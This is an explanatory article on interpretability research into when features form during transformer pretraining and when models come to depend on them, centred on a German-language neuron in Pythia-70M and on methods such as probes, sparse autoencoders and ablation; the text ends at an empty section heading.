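# When features form in transformer pretraining and when the model starts to use them

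## What it means for a feature to form and to be used

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long phase in which a program feeds it text and adjusts its weights so that it predicts what comes next. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of the weights saved during training. A feature is a property that the model represents internally, such as a passage being in German. With enough checkpoints, a researcher can find out when the model first represented a feature of its input and when its predictions began to depend on that representation.

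A model can represent a feature long before its predictions depend on it. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) found a neuron that separated German from English text thousands of training steps before its removal did much damage to the model's predictions. To say whether this gap is common, or why it happens, we first need to define "represent" and "depend on" in practice, and the definitions vary with the measurement method.

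### Inside the model

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each training step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at every position in a batch of text. The loss is the average surprise at the tokens that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

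Gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, which sets the size of the move, usually climbs during a short warm-up and decays afterwards.

Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding. Every layer adds its output to that list, and the running total is the residual stream, as defined in *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026). In Pythia-70M, a very small model that appears repeatedly in this literature, the stream holds 512 numbers per token and passes through 6 layers. In the largest Pythia model, it holds 5,120 numbers per token and passes through 36 layers.

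Attention heads and feed-forward neurons both write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then copies over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. A feed-forward neuron works on one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that activation to the stream. The unembedding matrix, or readout, is at the end of the model and has one row of weights $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product $h \cdot w_v$ of the stream's final state $h$ and the token's row, and higher scores become higher probabilities.

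A feature is sometimes represented by a single neuron that responds to one recognisable property, which interpretability researchers call a monosemantic neuron. Quirke and colleagues note that the typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several properties. Many studies therefore look for features as directions. A feature is then present to the extent that the whole vector of activations points in a certain direction, with many neurons each contributing a little.

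A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the use of these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are neurons, and it causes interference between features. If two directions of unit length have a dot product of 0.1, a token on which one feature is active at strength 5 gives a reading of 0.5 on the other, even though the other feature is absent. This interference is tolerable for rare features because two of them are seldom active on the same token.

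### Models with public checkpoints

Most developers publish only finished weights, so checkpoints from the middle of pretraining remain relatively rare, as *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) notes. Much of the work on feature formation uses one suite of models, Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a large, mostly English text collection, and then trained all eight again on a deduplicated copy. Within each set, the models trained on the same data in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens at 2,097,152 tokens per step. The team saved the weights at step 0, at every power of two up to step 512, and every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, which gives 154 checkpoints per model. By their count of other suites, the model with the fewest checkpoints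 had 30 in GPT-Neo, 8 in BLOOM and 2 in OPT.

Pythia had only one run for each size and data set, so it can't show how much any date depends on the particular run. To address this, van der Wal et al. (2025) released PolyPythias, which adds 45 runs, with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and about 7,000 checkpoints. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) had already released five GPT-2 Small and five GPT-2 Medium models trained with different seeds, with more than 600 checkpoints per run. These models were trained on OpenWebText, according to Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* page.

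Studies of multilingual questions usually use BLOOM, which *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) describes as the only recent multilingual model collection with public training checkpoints. Those checkpoints were too far apart for the fine-grained part of that study, so that part uses a model pretrained for the study on 16 languages, with about 257 million parameters and checkpoints saved at power-of-two steps and every 5,000 steps.

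The newer releases with dense checkpoints come largely from OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open model family. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used 37 early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, taken every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released all intermediate checkpoints of their 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, including those from the later stages on curated data and long documents. They name Marin and Apertus as other fully open releases that let researchers study intermediate stages. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, one trained mainly on natural language and the other with an emphasis on code. SmolLM2 (2025) also has public checkpoints, but *Learning is Forgetting*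 reports that they start comparatively late in training, so they are poorly suited to studying early features. Researchers still use the older suites. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026) uses Pythia and GPT-2 Small alongside OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

Tokens are a safer unit than steps for comparing training progress across model suites, because the number of tokens per step can differ. The last first-stage checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B in that study is step 1,413,814, and the stage covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so each step used roughly 4.2 million tokens, twice as many as in Pythia.

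*EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a longer run did consistently worse than models that had completed a full learning-rate schedule on the same number of tokens. This difference matters little for the order of events within one run, but it matters a good deal for anyone using a Pythia checkpoint at 20 billion tokens as a stand-in for a model that stopped there.

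### Readable, responsive, relied upon

The claim that a model "has" a feature at step 2,000 can mean three things, each tested with a different tool: an outside observer can read the feature from the activations, some component responds to it, or the output depends on it.

Researchers read a feature from activations with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to activations with known labels. The common logistic probe estimates the probability of the label as $\sigma(w \cdot a + b)$, where $a$ is the activation vector, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the fitting procedure sets $w$ and $b$. Quirke and colleagues used the smallest possible version, whose only input is the activation of one neuron. They recorded that activation on 10,000 German and 10,000 English examples, fitted the probe on 16,000 of these and scored it on the remaining 4,000. Such a probe classifies an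 example as German when the activation is above a cut-off.

A probe can succeed on a model that has learned nothing, because even a network with random weights passes on some information about which words it received. On sentence pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", Reblitz-Richardson measured an average probe accuracy of 0.586 at step 0, before training. He and colleagues control for this with probes on the untrained model, on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers.

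A probe that passes such checks still shows only that the information is present. He et al. followed grammatical number in Pythia-6.9B with prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", where the right continuation is "are" and the wrong one is "is". By step 512, after about 1.1 billion tokens, a probe on the final state identified the subject's number almost without error, while the model's own choice between the two verb forms was at chance. It stayed at chance even when they decoded the same states with the readouts of other intermediate checkpoints and kept the best result. This can happen because a probe finds whatever direction separates singular from plural, but the model's preference depends only on the direction $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$, and early in training the states may not differ along it. He et al. call the information "available" once a probe can decode it and "natively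 expressed" once the model's own output prefers the right answer. Chance performance on agreement doesn't rule out that the model was already using grammatical number for some other prediction.

Whether a component responds to a feature is a simple matter when the component is a neuron and the feature has a name: one looks at the texts on which the neuron fires. For features in superposition, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

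$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(a) \geq 0, \text{ mostly } 0$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds, and $f_i(a)$ is the feature's strength on the given token. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number or size of active features. The researcher then collects the tokens on which feature $i$ is strongest and tries to say what they have in common, so no one has to name the property in advance. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) acknowledge in *Crosscoding Through Time* that this step involves some subjectivity.

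SAEs trained with different seeds learn partly different features, as He and colleagues point out, so not every entry in a dictionary fitted at step 2,000 can be reliably matched to one in a dictionary fitted at step 3,000. Crosscoders avoid this problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints together. Bayazit and colleagues warn that very early checkpoints are often hard to decompose into sparse features, though their own crosscoders still reconstructed early activations acceptably. A feature that seems to appear late may therefore have been present before the method could find it. Even a feature that responds cleanly may not affect later computation in the model.

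Researchers test whether a model depends on a component by ablation, which means removing what the component contributes, running the model again, and comparing the losses. The simplest method is to set the activation to zero, but this can remove too much. If a neuron normally sits near some constant value, later parts of the model may have adjusted to that constant, and zeroing the neuron then damages them for reasons unrelated to the feature. Quirke and colleagues instead fixed their neuron at its average value on English text while running the model on German text. This removes only the signal that distinguishes German and keeps the constant in place.

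The next step is to trace how the damage reaches the output. A component can affect the output directly, because what it writes to the residual stream reaches the readout, or indirectly, through later components that read what it wrote. To measure the direct effect of a neuron, Quirke and colleagues recorded the activations of all later layers in an ordinary run, then ablated the neuron in a second run while holding those layers at their recorded values. To measure the indirect effect, they recorded the later layers' activations with the neuron ablated, then pasted them into a run in which the neuron worked normally.

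Ablation can underestimate or overestimate how much a model uses a feature. Suppose two neurons both fire on German text and a later component needs only one of them. Removing either neuron has no effect, but removing both deprives the component of the signal it needs. A study that tests neurons one at a time would therefore find that neither matters. Ablating a polysemantic neuron can cause the opposite error, because it removes several features at once and makes the one under study look more important than it is. The measured effect also depends on the text used for the test. If a feature matters for one token in a thousand, and those tokens are about as hard to predict as the rest, an ablation that raises their loss by half raises the average loss by only 0.05%.

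### Two dates and the gap between them

The formation time of a feature is the first checkpoint at which a stated measure detects it above a stated threshold. Its use time is the first checkpoint at which removing the feature changes the model's output by more than a stated amount. The gap is the use time minus the formation time.

Suppose a model trained with Pythia's batch size of 2,097,152 tokens has a neuron that detects recipes. A probe on the neuron first exceeds 0.9 accuracy at step 2,000, but ablating the neuron doesn't raise the loss on recipes by more than 1% until step 15,000. The gap is 13,000 steps, or about 27 billion tokens.

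Both thresholds were arbitrary. Let the same probe pass 0.8 at step 1,000 and 0.95 at step 5,000, and let the cost of ablation pass 0.5% at step 8,000 and 5% at step 40,000. The gap, in steps, then depends on the pair of thresholds:

| Formation threshold | Use at 0.5% of loss | Use at 1% | Use at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.80 | 7,000 | 14,000 | 39,000 |
| Accuracy 0.90 | 6,000 | 13,000 | 38,000 |
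| Accuracy 0.95 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 35,000 |

For the same neuron in the same training run, the gap between formation and use varies by a factor of 13 depending on the thresholds. Formation comes before use in every cell of the table, so the order is more reliable than any single number, but it can also change with the thresholds. If ablation already raised the loss by 0.1% at step 3,000, thresholds of 0.1% for use and 0.95 probe accuracy for formation would put use 2,000 steps before formation. Probe accuracy and loss are in different units, and no mathematical rule determines which value of one corresponds to which value of the other. A reported gap can be interpreted only alongside both thresholds, and preferably both curves.

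In real training runs, the step at which a feature appears to form also depends on the accuracy threshold. Reblitz-Richardson built sentence pairs in which mild words determine the moral character of an act, such as a lie told to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him, then trained probes on three types of construction and tested them on a fourth. In OLMo 2 1B, accuracy was above 0.60 by step 2,000, passed 0.70 by step 3,000 and reached 0.78 by step 5,000. The random split of the data into training and test pairs also affects the result. In a related test on the same sentences, with accuracy averaged over all layers and a threshold of 0.70, four random splits gave onsets at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000, even though the model and checkpoints were the same.

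To date when word categories become decodable from the rows of the readout, He and colleagues used a stricter rule. Accuracy had to be at least 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its value at initialisation, at three checkpoints in a row. This excludes false detections caused by the random initial weights or by a chance result at a single checkpoint. However, no rule can date an event more precisely than the checkpoint spacing allows. An event between steps 2,000 and 3,000 of a Pythia run has an uncertainty of 2.1 billion tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* samples its models roughly every 20 billion tokens, which is enough to put skills in order, but the invented gap of 27 billion tokens would span only one or two samples.

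### Loss, relocation and repurposing

A feature may not stay where it formed. Suppose the recipe neuron's probe accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.6 between steps 10,000 and 15,000. The model may no longer represent recipes anywhere (loss), or it may now represent them in another neuron or in a direction spread over many neurons (relocation). Or the neuron may have come to respond to something else, such as lists of any kind (repurposing).

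Loss and relocation happen to a feature, while repurposing happens to a component, so one neuron can be involved in two of these changes at once. If the recipe feature moves to a neuron in the next layer and the old neuron starts detecting lists, the feature has relocated and the old neuron has been repurposed. If the old neuron just stops activating, the feature has relocated without any repurposing of that neuron.

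The drop in accuracy is not enough to distinguish these cases. To establish that the feature was lost, a researcher has to search the rest of the model, with probes on the full residual stream at every layer, and find nothing. The probes need refitting at each checkpoint because a feature's direction can rotate during training. A probe fitted at step 10,000 may fail at step 15,000 even though the feature is still present. To establish that the feature moved, the researcher has to detect it in another component over the same stretch of training in which it declines in the first.

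Showing that a component has been repurposed requires the most evidence. Its old function has to fade, a new one has to appear in the same component, and ablation should show that the new function affects the output. Without the ablation test, a neuron whose activations have only drifted could be mistaken for one with a new function.

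## A German-language neuron that forms before the model depends on it

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found neurons in the finished Pythia-70M model that fire on text in one language, and showed that removing such a neuron badly hurts prediction in that language. Quirke and colleagues then traced the German neuron back through the training checkpoints, and their study raised the question of a gap between when a feature forms and when the model starts to use it. The neuron is L3N669, or neuron 669 in layer 3. Layers are numbered from zero, so it is in the fourth of six layers.

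### Scoring the neuron and removing it

All the test text came from the European Parliament section of the Pile. Parliamentary debates have much the same subjects and tone in both languages, so the probe had little to go on except the language itself. Quirke and colleagues scored their one-neuron probe by F1. This measure combines precision $P$, the share of examples labelled German that really are German, with recall $R$, the share of German examples that the probe labels correctly:

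$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Half of the 20,000 recorded activations were German, so a probe that labelled everything German would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. An F1 score is therefore informative only if it is above about 0.67. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.9 on the 4,000 held-out examples means the probe misses about 200 German examples and mislabels about 200 English ones. At an F1 of 0.97, it makes about 60 errors of each kind.

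A probe fitted on two languages can't distinguish a German detector from a detector of anything that isn't English. The label "German neuron" rests on earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, who classed this model's language neurons as monosemantic.

To measure use, Quirke and colleagues recorded the rise in loss on German text when they held the neuron at its English average, and split this damage into a direct and an indirect part. Let $L(x, y)$ be the loss when the neuron's own contribution reaches the readout in state $x$ and the later layers behave as they would with the neuron in state $y$, where 1 means working and 0 means ablated. Then

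$$\text{direct} = L(0,1) - L(1,1), \qquad \text{indirect} = L(1,0) - L(1,1), \qquad \text{total} = L(0,0) - L(1,1).$$

The direct and indirect parts don't have to add up to the total, because the loss isn't a linear function of the token scores. If either route alone is enough to keep the correct token's score well above the others, both parts are small, but the total can still be large.

The direct route is also visible in the weights. The dot product of the neuron's fixed output vector with a token's row in the readout measures how much the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's logit when it fires. Quirke and colleagues averaged this effect over 188 frequent German tokens and 188 frequent English ones, after discarding tokens common in both languages and tokens without letters. The English average stayed near zero throughout training, while the German average was strongly positive.

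So one effect of the neuron is to raise the probability of common German words regardless of the preceding words. The frequencies of single tokens, called unigram statistics, are among the first things a language model learns. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models on artificial text sampled from unigram and bigram models of the Pile (a bigram is a sequence of two tokens). The loss on this text fell early in training and then rose, consistent with the models relying first on these simple frequencies and then on richer patterns. The loss fell again later, once the models could learn the artificial statistics from the context. In the first phase, a signal that the text is German can improve a model's predictions because the model can then apply German word frequencies.

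### From checkpoint numbers to training steps

Quirke and colleagues date events by checkpoint number and don't give the corresponding steps. The numbers are ambiguous because Pythia has 11 checkpoints up to step 512 and then one every 1,000 steps. If the count starts at zero and includes every checkpoint, checkpoint 10 is step 512 and each later checkpoint $n$ is step $1{,}000 \times (n - 10)$. If the count includes only the evenly spaced checkpoints, checkpoint 10 is about step 10,000. Researchers have worked with both sets. *Basic facts about language models during training*, for example, used only the evenly spaced ones.

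The full list is the more likely reading. Quirke and colleagues credit TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying model internals, whose `transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained` module can load a checkpoint by its position in the list. They also saw the model gain most of its ability to predict both English and German around checkpoint 10. A language model's loss falls most steeply at the start of pretraining and flattens well before step 10,000, so such a large improvement fits step 512 far better. The conversion is an inference, so the table gives both readings.

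| Checkpoint | Step, full list | Step, evenly spaced only | What Quirke and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | about 10,000 | Loss on German trigrams drops; German-detecting neurons appear |
| 13 | 3,000 | about 13,000 | L3N669 has reached an F1 of 0.9 |
| 20 | 10,000 | about 20,000 | Ablating L3N669 raises loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | about 30,000 | F1 of 0.97; ablation has hardly affected the trigrams until now |
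| 100 | 90,000 | about 100,000 | Ablating L3N669 raises loss on German text by over 10% |

The two readings give different dates for when the neuron forms and when the model starts to depend on it, but the gap between those dates is the same. Under either reading, at most 87,000 steps, or about 180 billion of the run's roughly 300 billion tokens, passed between the neuron reaching an F1 of 0.9 and its ablation having an effect of more than 10%.

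L3N669 kept improving in accuracy until checkpoint 30, while most detectors of German peaked near checkpoint 10. This may be why Quirke and colleagues write in their workshop abstract that the neuron formed gradually, although the full paper places most of its formation in the early jump. The neuron formed quickly when the threshold for formation was 0.9, but took about seven times as many steps when it was 0.97.

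### How two working parts became one circuit

The loss increase from ablating L3N669 grows during training for a second reason besides the boost to common words. In the later layers, Quirke and colleagues found neurons that detect the beginning of a common German n-gram and promote its continuation, but only if L3N669 is active. They call these contextual n-grams.

To find them, the team searched German text for places where ablating L3N669 made predictions much worse through its effect on later layers. They kept trigrams that the model predicted well when intact and much worse without the neuron, provided that more of the damage came through later layers than through the neuron's direct effect on the output. To make sure that the trigram itself was responsible rather than the surrounding sentence, they placed each candidate after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German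 tokens and applied the filters again. This left 189 trigrams.

Around checkpoint 10, the model learned to predict nearly all of these trigrams at once, and its loss on them improved only marginally afterwards. Ablating L3N669 at that stage had almost no effect on this loss. The loss added by ablation then grew slowly over the rest of training, until it exceeded the intact model's own loss on the same trigrams. The model had a working German detector and a set of working trigram predictors early on, and it connected them over tens of thousands of steps. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning a circuit made of components that already existed.

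Two parts can join in this way without changing the prediction. Suppose, as an invented example, that a late neuron adds the evidence $n$ from the trigram's first two tokens, a contribution $g$ from the German neuron and a constant $b$, and fires only if the sum is positive. Early in training, the German neuron contributes nothing and $b$ is −1. Later, it contributes 1.5 on German text and $b$ has fallen to −2.5.

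| Input | Sum early in training | Sum late in training |
|---|---|---|
| German text, full match ($n = 2$) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The same, with the German neuron ablated | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| English text, accidental partial match ($n = 1.3$) | 0.3 | −1.2 |

The neuron fires equally strongly on German text before and after the model comes to depend on it, so the loss on the trigram doesn't change. Silencing the neuron by ablation was harmless at first, but no longer is. In the real model, however, the contextual n-grams don't correspond to individual neurons, as Quirke and colleagues note.

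### A reorganisation with no visible gain

Gradient descent follows the loss, so it is hard to explain why a model would slowly go through a large reorganisation that doesn't visibly improve its predictions. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the reorganisation reduces interference. There are very many n-grams, and each is rarely active, so the model probably stores many of them in superposition. Unrelated text will then partly activate the wrong n-gram, as in the last row of the table above. If the n-gram can activate only when the German neuron is on, most of these false activations stop.

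If the guess is right, the benefit would appear on text where the trigram neurons should not activate, most of it in other languages, rather than in the trigram loss. Each false activation avoided would lower the loss very little, and these reductions would be spread over the whole data set and most of the run. The average loss was already falling slowly in that period, so its curve would not show them as a separate drop. The measurements do rule out a sizeable gain on the trigrams themselves.

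Quirke and colleagues present the idea as speculation and ran no experiment on it. One could test it with the existing checkpoints by measuring how often the trigram predictors fire on English or French text before and after the joining. A more direct test would hold L3N669's activation at its level on German text while the finished model reads English. If the interference account is right, trigram predictors should then start to fire in the wrong contexts and the English loss should rise. But the neuron would also raise the loss directly by promoting common German words, so the experiment would need to separate the two effects.

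### How far the timeline can be trusted

Quirke and colleagues stress that they picked the trigrams by hand and make no claim about German n-grams in general. Their filter kept only trigrams that depend on L3N669. That dependence hardly existed before checkpoint 30, so the selection must reflect the model late in training, and the trigrams' eventual dependence on the neuron follows from how they were chosen. The model's ability to predict them without the neuron near checkpoint 10 is more informative, because the filter did not guarantee it. The rise in dependence also appears in the loss on ordinary German text, which involved no such selection.

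The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because only trigrams with a low loss were included in the set. If the average loss is 3.0 on German text and 0.3 on a chosen trigram, the same increase of 0.3 per token is 10% of the first figure and 100% of the second.

Redundancy is a more serious worry, because ablating one neuron can have little effect if others carry the same signal. L3N669 was one of 229 neurons that passed an F1 of 0.85 at some point in training, and Quirke and colleagues ablated them one at a time. The early ablations therefore show that the model didn't need this particular neuron, but it may already have been using the information that the text was German. Redundancy probably doesn't explain the whole delay, since most of the other detectors faded between checkpoints 10 and 15, yet ablating L3N669 still barely affected the trigrams up to checkpoint 30. But a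 few others survived, so only ablating all the German detectors together at each checkpoint would show when the model began to use that information.

Many abilities might also appear together in the early jump simply because the optimiser has begun to take large steps. Quirke and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open. Pythia's learning rate rises linearly over the first 1% of training, or 1,430 steps, so on the full-list reading, checkpoint 10 falls about a third of the way through this increase. The sum of the learning rates up to step 256 is equivalent to about 23 steps at the full rate, compared with 92 by step 512 and 350 by step 1,000. The weights can therefore move far more between neighbouring checkpoints here than they could slightly earlier.

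Jumps can also arise without any warm-up. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* studies a simplified transformer that has to estimate n-gram statistics from its prompt, and proves that the gradient of the loss is nearly zero at solutions based on shorter n-grams. Training can therefore linger at a bigram solution before it moves to a trigram one. To distinguish between the two explanations for Pythia, someone would have to train the same model with a longer or shorter warm-up and see whether the timing of the jump changes.

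Denser checkpoints would also help, because the original suite has none between steps 512 and 1,000. Dahiya (2026), in *pythia 160m seed42 dense*, released a rerun of Pythia-160M with a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000. Its loss differs from the original model's by 0.287 at step 1,000 and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onward, so the two runs differ most around when the jump occurs. The rerun could show how a German detector forms, but probably not how the model comes to depend on it, because it ends at step 10,000, when L3N669 accounted for only 0.4% of the loss in the original study.

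The warm-up has much less bearing on how slowly the model came to depend on the neuron. On either reading of the checkpoint numbers, the warm-up ended well before ablating the neuron began to hurt performance substantially.

### Sudden skills and gradual wiring

The gradual joining matters beyond German because an influential theory holds that networks learn everything in sudden steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a network knows comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure, and at any moment the network either has it or doesn't. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. If the $k$-th quantum helps with a fraction $p_k$ of predictions, and these fractions follow a power law, then a network that has learned the first $n$ quanta has a loss that also follows a power law:

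$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

The theory explains why the loss of large models falls smoothly as they grow, even though each skill is learned abruptly. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial data set of 500 tasks. Each task was to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones, and some tasks appeared much more often than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, and the average loss over all tasks declined smoothly.

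Their evidence from language models was weaker. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on a few tokens dropped at one size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They attribute the improvement at several sizes to tokens that draw on many quanta at once. They also concede that a smooth process might be the simpler description, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete.

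The German circuit partly fits this picture. The trigram loss fell abruptly, with the reservation about the warm-up, but the model's dependence on L3N669 grew gradually. This gradual curve could still be consistent with quanta, because Quirke and colleagues plot the median over 189 trigrams with a band for the middle half. Such a plot would look smooth even if each trigram became dependent on L3N669 in one sudden step at a different time. Curves for single trigrams would show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

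That defence doesn't address the definition of a quantum, which is something that lowers the loss once the network has learned it. The joining had no visible effect on the loss. Quirke and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the model, but they suggest that circuits that rearrange existing mechanisms may develop differently from circuits that improve predictions directly.

Later versions of the theory allow skills to build on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete units and compares the original model with a "domino" model, which predicts a faster fall of the loss over training steps. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, give each quantum a set of prerequisites. In their account the time needed to acquire a quantum $q$ is

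$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q},$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that require it and $\kappa_q$ is the difficulty of learning it given what the network already has. A prerequisite lowers $\kappa_q$, but a skill in high demand may not wait for it. In one experiment on artificial logic tasks, Minniti and colleagues varied how often the network saw composite tasks relative to the simpler tasks on which they could build. At a ratio of 1.1 the network learned the simpler tasks first. At a ratio of 5 it learned most of the composite ones first, apparently by a direct shortcut.

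The German trigrams look like such a shortcut, because the model first learned them without using its language detector. It later rebuilt this skill on top of the detector, at the same level of performance. The theory of Minniti and colleagues doesn't account for this rebuilding, since it describes a network's state as the set of quanta acquired so far, which can only grow. Their experiments covered logic tasks and a transformer that turns numerals into English number names, so they don't show whether such rebuilding is common in language models.

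### Other languages, sizes and model families

Context neurons, which respond to the kind of text being processed, also exist for contexts other than German and in models other than Pythia-70M. Gurnee and colleagues report them for several languages in Pythia-70M, for programming code in Pythia-1B, and for the source of a text in Pythia-6.9B. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, and shows how such a neuron can get its information. Some attention heads spread their weight broadly over the preceding text, largely regardless of what the tokens are. Together they supply something close to a running average of the passage, from which a neuron can detect the variety of English. These findings make it plausible that context neurons are widespread, but they all come from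 fully trained models, so they don't show when the neurons form or when the model starts to use them.

Two studies of other model families examined whether languages come to share neurons during pretraining. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) identified the neurons that encode linguistic features in each language in BLOOM models of three sizes, and tracked how much they overlapped between languages. The overlap tended to grow during pretraining, with severe drops at some points, especially in the smaller models, and it correlated strongly with performance on syntactic and semantic tasks. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* scored every neuron on how well it detects a given concept in a given language, to see whether separate neurons for "house", "casa" and "Haus" are replaced by shared ones. Both studies looked at neurons that detect features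 or concepts within a language, whereas L3N669 detects the language itself, and neither repeated the comparison of probe accuracy with ablation cost over training.

The early n-gram phase has broader support. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found similar phases in the predictions of many models, including a growing reliance on longer n-grams. But predictions alone can't show which internal parts produce them. The model kept predicting the German trigrams equally well while training rewired the circuit behind those predictions.

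The most direct replication would use *PolyPythias*, which includes nine further training runs of the 70-million-parameter model. Because a different random start assigns functions to different neurons, neuron 669 would have no special role in those runs, and the search for German detectors would have to be repeated in each. Ten runs would show whether one detector regularly outlasts the others, and whether the model always takes tens of thousands of steps to come to depend on it.

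## Neurons and layers that lose their first function

L3N669 was unusual in keeping its early function. In Pythia-70M, 229 of the 12,288 neurons (about 2%) passed the F1 threshold of 0.85 for German. Most of them lost that accuracy between checkpoints 10 and 15, which are about ten billion tokens apart on either reading of the checkpoint numbers. When Quirke and colleagues ablated them one at a time, most of the ablations had no noticeable effect on the loss in German or English.

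Choosing neurons by their best score guarantees some decline afterwards, because any fluctuating score is lower after its peak. But this doesn't explain why so many neurons declined over the same few checkpoints.

### What became of the German detectors

Quirke and colleagues call these neurons "unlearned" in their results and "quickly repurposed" in their list of open questions. The second term is a stronger claim, and their measurements don't support it. They tracked only how well each neuron detected German and how much ablating it hurt the model's performance, not what else it responded to.

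L3N669 kept improving while most of the other neurons declined, so the model as a whole did not lose the feature. The signal may have become concentrated in fewer neurons. That would be a limited form of relocation, because L3N669 was already a good detector.

What happened to the other neurons is less clear. Some may have stopped firing, some may have taken on a new function, and others may have kept responding to German but started responding to other text too. A neuron that fires on every German example and half of the English ones has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.67, so its F1 is 0.8. It would no longer meet the threshold of 0.85, even though it still responded to German as before.

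A researcher could test for repurposing by recording which texts make each of these neurons fire most strongly at each checkpoint, using varied text rather than only parliamentary debates. If a neuron begins to respond to a new property, ablating it should then raise the loss on text with that property, while ablating it at checkpoint 10 should not. Nearly all weights change quickly at this stage, so the study would also need a comparison group of neurons that never detected German, taken from the same layers. If their responses changed just as much, the German detectors would not be a special case.

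### When many neurons carry the same signal

The model may have used the German detectors even though ablating any one of them had little effect. Suppose 200 of them contributed equally at checkpoint 10 and their effects added up. If together they accounted for 10% of the loss on German text, each would account for 0.05%, too little to see on a plot scaled to show L3N669's later effect. If some of the neurons duplicated each other, ablating one of them could have no effect at all.

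Quirke and colleagues describe ablating "one or more" German neurons in their methods section, but they report results only for single neurons, so the paper contains no test of whether the neurons mattered as a group. They also ablated the 229 neurons only at every tenth checkpoint. Probably only one of those checkpoints, checkpoint 10, falls in the short period when most of these neurons were accurate.

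Redundant components need not be active at the same time. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model that repaired some of the damage from an ablation as it ran. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways: the layer's direct effect on the score of the model's preferred answer, and the total change in that score when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

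For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. It should normally be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of their input. In one example, after the team ablated attention layer 18, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than in the intact model. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less after the ablation. For the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. Ablating a layer that directly added 1.0 to the score would therefore lower the score by only about 0.3.

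McGrath and colleagues warn that a component may be important even if ablating it does little. Researchers studying GPT-2 Small had earlier found similar backup heads and suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. However, they ablated whole layers of a finished model, so their result doesn't show whether Pythia-70M could compensate for a missing neuron at step 512.

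A researcher would have to ablate the German detectors together at several checkpoints between 10 and 15. They would also have to monitor later layers, because a component that compensates only after damage might not be among the 229. Quirke and colleagues' measure of direct effects already excludes such compensation. To exclude it from indirect effects, the researcher would have to identify the later components whose contributions change and ablate those too. If the loss still didn't rise, it would be reasonable to conclude that the model had represented German in many neurons without using them.

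### Selective channels in an image network

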